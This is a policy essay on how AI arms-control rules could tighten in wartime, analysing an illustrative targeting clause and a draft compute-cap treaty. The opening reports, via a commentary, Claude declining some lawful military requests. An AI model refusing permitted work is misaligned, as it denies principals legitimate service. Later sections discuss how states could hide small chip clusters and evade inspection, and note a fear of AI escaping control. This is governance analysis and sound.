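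The dispute also suggests that a model's own refusals are a clumsy way to enforce a wartime limit. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the Pentagon, the court record describes Claude declining some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. None of these tasks is surveillance of Americans or use of an autonomous weapon. Anthropic built a separate version, Claude Gov, to handle more national security work. A later disagreement over a sensitive overseas operation made the Pentagon more worried that Claude might fail it when needed. These reports show friction between a supplier and a military, but not how much the model affected any battle.

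### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any existing treaty. It assumes that a peacetime AI agreement already exists and adds duties for a party at war.

1. This article applies to a party from the moment it is in an armed conflict, whether or not it acknowledges one, until military operations have generally closed. It covers only uses connected with that conflict.
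2. The party's forces may not use an AI system to choose people as targets and attack them without a human decision on each attack. They may not use one in any attack whose effects the responsible commander cannot reasonably predict.
3. Before using an AI system to find or suggest targets, or to damage an enemy's networks, the party must review the version it will use for that task. An earlier review counts if the version and the task are the same. In an emergency, the highest operational command may approve the use for up to thirty days while the review continues.
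4. Transport, maintenance, medical care, translation and defence of the party's own networks may continue under the peacetime rules.

The first step uses the same trigger as common Articles 2 and 3 of the Geneva Conventions. Even a ten-minute border clash would bring the restrictions into force, but they would apply only to the army's actions in that clash.

Like the rule on tear gas, the second step is stricter in war than in policing. Police may use face-recognition software to find a suspect and send an officer to check, but in war the same match could not by itself start an attack. The content comes from the first half of a plan in the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. That half would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and the second half would restrict all others by type of target, area,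 duration and scale. Under the illustrative clause, automatic defences against incoming rockets could stay switched on. Negotiators would have to decide whether a fighter jet with a pilot inside counts as an object or a person.

The review in the third step comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The provisional decision comes from the emergency listing of cultural sites, and the senior approval comes from the rules on attacking those sites. The thirty-day limit is new, and without it a temporary approval could last for the whole war.

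The fourth step resembles the Montreux Convention's treatment of merchant ships, and it carries the same risk that a belligerent will disguise a military use as a civilian one.

### One model on the first day of a war

Suppose an army rents a single general-purpose model from a commercial provider. In peacetime it uses the model to order spare parts, sort satellite images and watch its networks for intruders. During exercises the model also suggests targets. Then missiles from a neighbouring country hit two air bases. The clause applies from the first missile, even though the neighbour calls the attack a limited punitive action.

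AI systems can keep ordering spare parts during armed conflict as they did before. Nobody has to stop a supply system to check whether it is lawful, which matters when an army needs fuel in several places at once.

Whether sorting satellite images requires a review depends on the purpose. The engineers may keep using the model to find flooded roads and broken bridges, but intelligence officers need a review before using it to pick out missile launchers for the air force to bomb. The objection that one model serves every purpose is strongest here, because the officers can submit their request through the engineers' account and get a usable answer.

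The best reply to this objection is that the clause regulates tasks, and an army can separate tasks even when one model performs them all. It can give the engineers an account with no access to targeting data or weapons, and keep a record of every request. This would be familiar to commanders, who already control who may fire a weapon or open a secret file. It also works better than asking the provider to train the model to refuse, which would probably block some of the engineers' lawful requests. But a record only reveals misuse afterwards, and an officer can get around the separation by bringing in a photograph on a memory stick. The reply therefore only partly answers the objection, and it depends on the army's willingness to police itself.

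Defending the army's own networks may continue too. But by noon the technicians have traced an intrusion to a server in the enemy's capital and want the model to break in and disable it. This new task needs a review, even though the model and the technicians are the same.

Using the model to suggest targets causes the most trouble. The army's lawyers reviewed it for this use in January, but the provider replaced the model in April, so the January review no longer counts. If the army kept the old version, it can switch back that morning. Otherwise, the highest operational command can approve the new version for thirty days while specialists repeat the tests.

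Even then, a person must decide on each attack against people. Suppose twelve analysts work eight-hour shifts and need twenty minutes to check each of the model's suggestions. Together they can check 288 a day. If the model produces 1,000 a day, the analysts will face strong pressure to spend about six minutes on each one instead of twenty. The clause cannot prevent that unless "human decision" includes some minimum requirement, such as looking at the evidence behind the suggestion. The experts' report leaves much of this open, and Russia wants each government to decide it.

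A defender can prepare for these rules by keeping a reviewed version in reserve, and the emergency approval covers anything newer for the first month. This answers the objection that the rules would slow a defender down when it is attacked, while the attacker, who knew the date, could finish its reviews beforehand. Using an unreviewed model can also weaken the defence, since bombing the wrong building does nothing to stop an invasion.

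Some evidence suggests that a country under attack may accept such limits. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), relaying the Guardian, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol on autonomous weapons or were open to one. But being open to a protocol does not bind Ukraine, which had earlier accepted a ban on landmines and later tried to suspend it. The reply works reasonably well for the first weeks of a war. It is weaker for the second year, when the enemy changes its methods every few days and each new version of the software has to wait for a test.

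### Secrecy, outsiders and armed groups

Secrecy is harder to deal with than delay. The survivors of an air strike cannot tell whether an analyst studied the target for twenty minutes or just clicked a button, and the army will classify the records that would show which happened.

A treaty could require each party to preserve those records in a form nobody can alter, and to deposit a sealed copy with a neutral body until the war ends. The parties could also announce that a review has taken place without publishing its findings. The American lawsuit suggests that providers may become useful witnesses, since it put details of refused military requests on the public record during the dispute. Such evidence might help a court later, but it would do little during the war, when each side has to decide whether the enemy is still keeping the rule, and there is currently no good solution to that problem.

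The drafters also have to specify what duties a party has toward an enemy outside the treaty. A party's enemy would probably be outside it in most cases at first, because the United States, Russia and Israel all oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons. The drafters could copy the Second Protocol on cultural property and protect only outsiders that accept and follow the rules. For the bans in the second step, the Geneva approach of keeping the rule whatever the enemy does is better, because the people it protects include civilians who had no say in whether their government joined. Governments will find this approach harder to accept, and some may stay out of the treaty because of it.

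Armed groups cannot become parties to a treaty between states, but states can write rules that bind them, as they did in Common Article 3. A militia could follow a simple ban on attacking people without a human decision, but few armed groups have engineers and lawyers available to meet a duty to review software. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could get autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit these weapons (Anews).

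A treaty could therefore put part of the duty on the states where AI providers are based, by requiring those states to make providers close accounts that an armed group uses for targeting. That would work for models that customers reach over the internet, but not for models that anyone can download, because a group running its own copy has no account to close.

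## AI training limits that tighten in armed conflict

None of the seven precedents lowers a cap on capability when fighting starts, so a training limit that did so would be new.

### Why war might call for a stricter limit

War can greatly speed up research. In June 1941 the United States created the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid universities and companies to work on radar, penicillin and other wartime problems. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, in *America, Jump-Started* (2023), found that it spent ten to a hundred times what the government had previously been investing in research. The places that received the money were still centres of invention in the 1970s. A similar effort on AI could produce dangerous capabilities years earlier than anyone had planned for.

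War also shortens testing. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing one. The decision was defensible because its physicists trusted the simple design and had almost no uranium to spare. But nobody understands a large AI model as well as those physicists understood that bomb.

War also increases secrecy. During the same war, the US Patent Office ordered about 11,000 inventors to keep their inventions secret. If a government hides its AI work, outside researchers cannot point out its mistakes, and the enemy may assume the worst and speed up its own work.

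This evidence supports a limit on wartime research more than it supports one that starts only when fighting does. The United States began organising scientists for war in June 1940, about eighteen months before it entered the Second World War, so a limit triggered by armed conflict would have missed the start of the effort. AI companies also already spend heavily, so wartime funding would add less. A war over Taiwan might even slow AI development, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processor chips.

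It is also unclear whether computation is the right thing to cap. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues for verified compute limits on military AI and hypothesises that computation tracks specific risks more closely in military systems than in AI generally. This may well be wrong for small systems, since training software to recognise tanks takes far less computation than training a chatbot.

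### Why a state under attack might refuse

A government that is losing a war may see a training limit as an obstacle to its survival. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a state is more likely to break an AI agreement that leaves it too little control over its own affairs. He expects damage to a state's reputation to be the main deterrent unless the parties can switch off each other's chips. A government with enemy troops near its capital will not worry much about its reputation.

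A training cap that tightens when a war begins also favours the attacker, like the mine ban treaty's rule against withdrawing during a war. The attacker can finish training its models before it attacks, and the defender may then be unable to catch up.

Supporters of a cap can reply that the defender keeps its existing models and is only barred from building better ones, which is a smaller sacrifice than giving up ships or mines. They can add that if very advanced AI would escape human control, building it would not save the country. That second reply will persuade only governments that believe the AI would escape, and wartime leaders may decide that a model somewhat above the cap carries a small risk while the invasion is certain.

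### The draft agreement

The most detailed text to test is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. Artificial superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will to adopt their proposal.

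The main limits are these:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, which is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the further training of a finished model. The commentary aims this at models that predate the agreement, many of which are already above the main cap.
- Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval beforehand from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the site.
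- Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

These limits are low by current standards. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by 2025. People could keep using those models.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General, who can immediately change the FLOP thresholds and the permitted cluster size if waiting would pose a security risk. Such a change expires after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

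Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration and includes a supreme-interests clause that lets a state withdraw with twelve months' notice. During those months, the departing state must hand over its monitored chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machinery or make them permanently unusable. The text on the website If Anyone Builds It has the same terms but names a different agency to receive the notice. Scher and colleagues say they found little precedent for such exit duties. The agreement does not bar states from withdrawing during a war.

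None of the articles provides for a war between the parties. An earlier text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), also sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP and explicitly covers military systems, but its obligations do not mention war either. It would let an international agency adjust the cap. Such an agency might keep working if two of its members went to war, but a council of only those two states could not.

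### What a war between the United States and China would do

Suppose the two countries go to war and each sends the other's inspectors home. From then on, no new training run above 10^22 FLOP can get approval anywhere in the coalition. A Brazilian company that wants to train a Portuguese-language model with 3 × 10^22 FLOP needs signatures from both belligerents, even though Brazil is not in the war. Runs that already have approval can apparently continue, because the draft requires consent only before training begins.

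The Council can't loosen the limits without consensus, so the old figures stand if members disagree. The Director-General can tighten them in an emergency, but a cut in the cap to 10^23 on 1 March, for example, would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both wanted to keep it. Either country might be able to cancel the cut sooner, because each can veto the Technical Body's decisions and the draft does not clearly suspend that veto during the thirty days. The Director-General could also use the emergency power to raise the thresholds, because nothing limits it to lowering them.

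The Technical Body would gradually weaken, because the two belligerents fund it and must agree on its budget. They must also agree on a successor when the Director-General's four-year term ends.

Article VII would cause problems sooner. If the Technical Body decides that it can no longer verify what a set of chips is doing, the owner has to turn them off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that they stay off. With the inspectors gone, this rule could apply to most of the AI hardware in both countries, including the machines that run existing models for hospitals and supply depots. Either government could veto the decision and probably would.

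So the deadlock would make the agreement stricter on paper than it was in peacetime, though no one would have chosen that result. Both armies would find this intolerable. For example, a defender that wanted to use 5 × 10^22 FLOP to adapt an old model to a new dialect would need its enemy's written permission.

Leaving the treaty lawfully would take a year, and the state would lose its chips. A belligerent is far more likely to announce that it is suspending the treaty, as the naval powers did in 1939.

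### How long sixteen chips take

A wartime cap has to fit the amount of hardware that people may own without supervision. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40 per cent of that speed. Sixteen of them then perform

16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

Dividing each limit by this rate gives the time an unmonitored cluster needs to reach that limit. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which is faster.

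| Total computation | 16 chips at 40% utilisation | 16 chips on the draft's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 6 months | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 2 years |

The peacetime numbers fit together reasonably well. Someone with sixteen hidden chips would need years to exceed the main cap, and would probably give up or get caught first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives making a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long as an example of a suitable goal for verification. A company with 1,600 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days. Limiting a cheater to sixteen chips would make that run take 100 times as long, which roughly matches the paper's example.

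If the cap fell to 10^23 in wartime, a training run on the same sixteen chips could exceed it in six months or less, which is less time than many wars last. Restoring the five-year delay would mean cutting the limit on unmonitored clusters from sixteen H100s to 1.6. MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the new limit would equal roughly five to sixteen home machines.

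Enforcing that would be very difficult. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but that finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard. They consider a limit of eight chips possible, which would stretch a 10^23 FLOP training run to about a year. Police in a country under bombardment would not search universities for servers with two chips. A government would have to register these small clusters in peacetime, which the draft does not require.

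### Four ways to write the wartime rule

A lower cap is the most obvious design, but there are at least three others.

| Design | What changes when war starts | What it demands of a belligerent |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cap | The limit falls from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, and the unmonitored cluster shrinks | Smaller models, and control of very small clusters |
| Freeze on approvals | Nobody may start a new run above 10^22 FLOP | No new medium-sized models |
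| Constant cap with a wartime withdrawal bar | The limits stay the same, but no belligerent may leave until the conflict ends | Keeping its peacetime promise |
| Duties on outsiders | Suppliers stop sending chips to belligerents, and cloud hosts refuse to train models for them | Nothing directly |

A treaty that lowers the cap also needs a rule for training runs already under way. If a run has used 5 × 10^23 FLOP when the limit drops to 10^23, the treaty has to specify whether the developer must delete the model, stop training or finish the run. Allowing developers to finish is the easiest rule to obey, but under it a government that expected a war would start several large runs the week before.

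The case for lowering the cap anyway is that a fixed cap loosens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that pace, 10^24 FLOP after two years of war would achieve what took nine times as much computation at the start, and a tenfold cut in the cap would offset just over two years of progress. The draft tries to prevent this by banning research into better methods, but that ban would be even harder to police in wartime than the cap, since a few people with ordinary computers can do some of the research.

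A freeze is simpler because it sets a single limit and needs no new figure for hidden clusters. It also still allows small adaptations, because 1,600 chips can perform 10^22 FLOP in only about four and a half hours. The draft would unintentionally produce a freeze if its two leading members went to war with each other. A deliberate freeze could apply only to the belligerents, so the Brazilian company could continue with approval from neutral inspectors. It would still favour an attacker that had trained its models beforehand.

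The constant cap is the least demanding option for a state at war, and governments have already accepted something similar in the landmine and nuclear ban treaties. The draft would need two changes: inspectors from states outside the war would replace the enemy's, and a new sentence in Article XV would delay any withdrawal until the conflict ends.

The usual objection to such a bar is that it drives states to leave while they are still at peace. Finke recommends only four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre took about that long and a party must be able to react if an outsider starts to catch up. With such a short notice period, a threatened state could leave shortly before a war. The draft's rule on surrendering chips discourages this far more than the notice period, since a government that expects an invasion will not want to scrap its data centres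 first. The same rule could also deter that government from ever joining.

Duties on countries outside the war depend least on the belligerents' restraint. They are plausible because so few companies supply key parts of the AI chip industry. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Under Article VI of the draft, sales of AI chips to other parties have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-parties have a presumption of denial. A wartime clause could apply the presumption of denial to parties that are at war.

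Such a cut-off would do almost nothing in the first months of a war, because each belligerent would keep the AI chips it already had, and these last a few years. In a long war, it would slow a belligerent's AI programme. A cloud provider can refuse a customer the same day, but the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, can use their own data centres.

The larger doubt is whether the suppliers would be outsiders. In a war between the United States and China, Taiwan might be the battlefield, and the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are all American allies. Turkey could close its straits to both Russia and Ukraine because it was on tolerable terms with each. China would see a chip embargo run by American allies as part of the war. Under the law of neutrality, the embargo would also have to apply equally to both armies.

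Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their permission. An enemy would refuse to renew its permission on the first day of a war. Few armies would build their logistics on chips that an opponent could turn off, so this measure suits a peacetime agreement better than a wartime one. Placing important data centres in third countries carries less of that risk if the host is truly neutral, although the owner would still give another government power over its machines.

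### Does self-defence override the cap?

A state that wants to break the cap will probably argue that it is defending itself. Under Article 14 of the International Law Commission's 2011 articles, a state exercising its right of self-defence under the UN Charter may suspend a treaty, in whole or in part, but only as far as the treaty is incompatible with that defence. Article 15 bars an aggressor from ending, leaving or suspending a treaty because of the war it started if it would benefit from doing so.

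This is fair on paper, because it releases the victim from the cap and keeps the attacker bound. But in a war between the United States and China, each would call the other the aggressor and could veto a Security Council resolution that contradicted its claim. Both would then suspend the cap, so the two articles would lead to the same result that the naval treaties produced openly.

The opposing argument is that a training limit does not prevent self-defence, because a state can still fight with its army, its missiles and every AI model it already has. Article 14 allows suspension only where a treaty is incompatible with self-defence, and losing an advantage does not meet that test. According to the Commission's commentary, the right to suspend also does not override provisions designed for armed conflict, such as the Geneva Conventions. A cap that expressly continued in war would have a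 good claim to count as such a provision. The MIRI draft would not, because it does not specify whether its cap continues in war.

The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons can be used to argue both for and against applying AI training limits in wartime. The Court did not think that environmental treaties were meant to deprive a state of its right of self-defence, and a government could say the same of an AI treaty that never mentions war. But the Court also said that a weapon already unlawful in itself does not become lawful because a state uses it for a legitimate purpose, so a country may not use sarin even to defend itself against an attack.

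The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the outcome. The court held that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but that it could not decide whether this was so in an extreme case of self-defence "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake". Any state at war that breaks a cap on AI training will claim that its survival is at stake.

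An explicit clause is therefore the best legal protection. It could state that the cap binds a party even while it is defending itself, and that Article 14 does not apply. Some governments would refuse to sign a treaty with this clause, but it is better to learn that during negotiations than when a war begins.

Article XII of the draft uses self-defence for another purpose. It cites Article 51 of the UN Charter to justify attacks on data centres, as a last resort, if credible evidence shows that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These attacks may include pre-emptive strikes, although many lawyers doubt that Article 51 permits force before an armed attack. During a war, each side could cite self-defence both to excuse its own training runs and to justify bombing the other's data centres.

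### Triggers that someone can stage

The Geneva Conventions' low threshold for armed conflict suits the protection of prisoners but would not suit a limit on AI training. A government might arrange a ten-minute exchange of fire if that would cut a rival's permitted training by 90%.

The leader in AI would have the most to gain from a lower cap. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The cap would stop both countries from building large new models but let them keep their old ones, so the leader would keep its advantage. China would have reason to suspect that any American provocation was aimed at its data centres as well as its navy.

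Most armed conflicts are also unrelated to the danger the cap addresses. The United States has considered itself in armed conflict with al-Qaeda and similar groups since 2001. If any armed conflict triggered the wartime limits, the United States would have been under them for a quarter of a century because of drone strikes on militants.

Enforcing the agreement could also trigger the wartime cap. If a party bombs an illegal data centre in another country under Article XII, the parties promise not to treat the strike as aggression, but humanitarian law still begins to apply because one state has used armed force against another. If the cap used the same trigger, it would bind the state enforcing the treaty as tightly as the state that broke it.

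A drafter could limit the trigger to fighting that lasts at least a week between states that each have more than, say, 10,000 monitored H100s. States outside the war could then confirm the facts by majority vote. The belligerents would be excluded, as they are when the cultural property committee considers a site in their own war. Waiting for the vote would do little harm, because the peacetime cap would still apply. The lower wartime cap could lapse after ninety days unless the same states renewed it. A cap that stays the same in peace and war avoids the problem almost entirely, because a false alarm would affect only a state's right to leave the treaty.

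### When the inspectors leave

Losing inspection is more dangerous than a week's delay in lowering the cap. A data centre with 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation can pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. In a week without inspection it could perform 24 times the permitted amount, and in a month roughly 100 times.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the agency's inspectors left in early July. They returned in August to watch the refuelling of the undamaged Bushehr power reactor and later visited other sites that had not been bombed. At the end of 2025 Iran was still keeping them out of the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and the agency could not verify what had happened to Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per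 cent, which is close to weapons grade. The IAEA had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of it before the attack.

Inspection has survived much heavier fighting at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe. Russian troops seized the plant in March 2022, and the IAEA set up a permanent team there that September. Team members have crossed the front line to relieve one another. Russia has at times kept them out of parts of the plant, and a drone hit one of the agency's vehicles in December 2024. But neither side has forced the team out, because a release of radiation would harm both and the inspectors mostly report on safety.

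A data centre in wartime would be more like Natanz than Zaporizhzhia. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping to prepare the ground for the attack, and an army could accuse AI inspectors of the same with better reason. Under the draft, each party registers the location, type and number of its clustered chips and updates the list every 90 days. One reason the proposal gives for keeping chips in fewer places is that they are easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. In a war, the register would be a target list, so a belligerent would start moving its chips.

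War would also make inspections harder to carry out. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights, but a country at war may have no such airport. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites, need the Council's consensus. Read literally, this rule lets either of the Council's first two members block an inspection of itself, even in peacetime.

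Some safeguards could remain after inspectors leave. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If inspectors have already fitted slow cables, a government would have to obtain and install faster ones before training, which takes time, and others may notice the deliveries. Satellites could show that a large data centre was drawing power, though not what it was computing. Inspectors from countries outside the war would be more welcome than the enemy's, particularly if they reported only whether a site had kept to the cap and withheld its location from the other side until the war ended.

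Sealed recorders could store evidence until inspectors return, much as the IAEA uses cameras and seals when nobody is on site. Inspectors who return to an Iranian plant can weigh the uranium there, but counting the chips in a data centre wouldn't reveal a model that was trained during the war and stored elsewhere. Recorded workloads would help, because inspectors could rerun a sample and compare the results, but only if the recorders had survived and the owner had left them connected.

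A gap in the record would also be hard to interpret, since either a missile or a technician hiding a violation could have destroyed the recorder. Article II of the draft presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. A wartime version should not extend that presumption to missing logs, because a state might then use a damaged recorder to justify another air strike.
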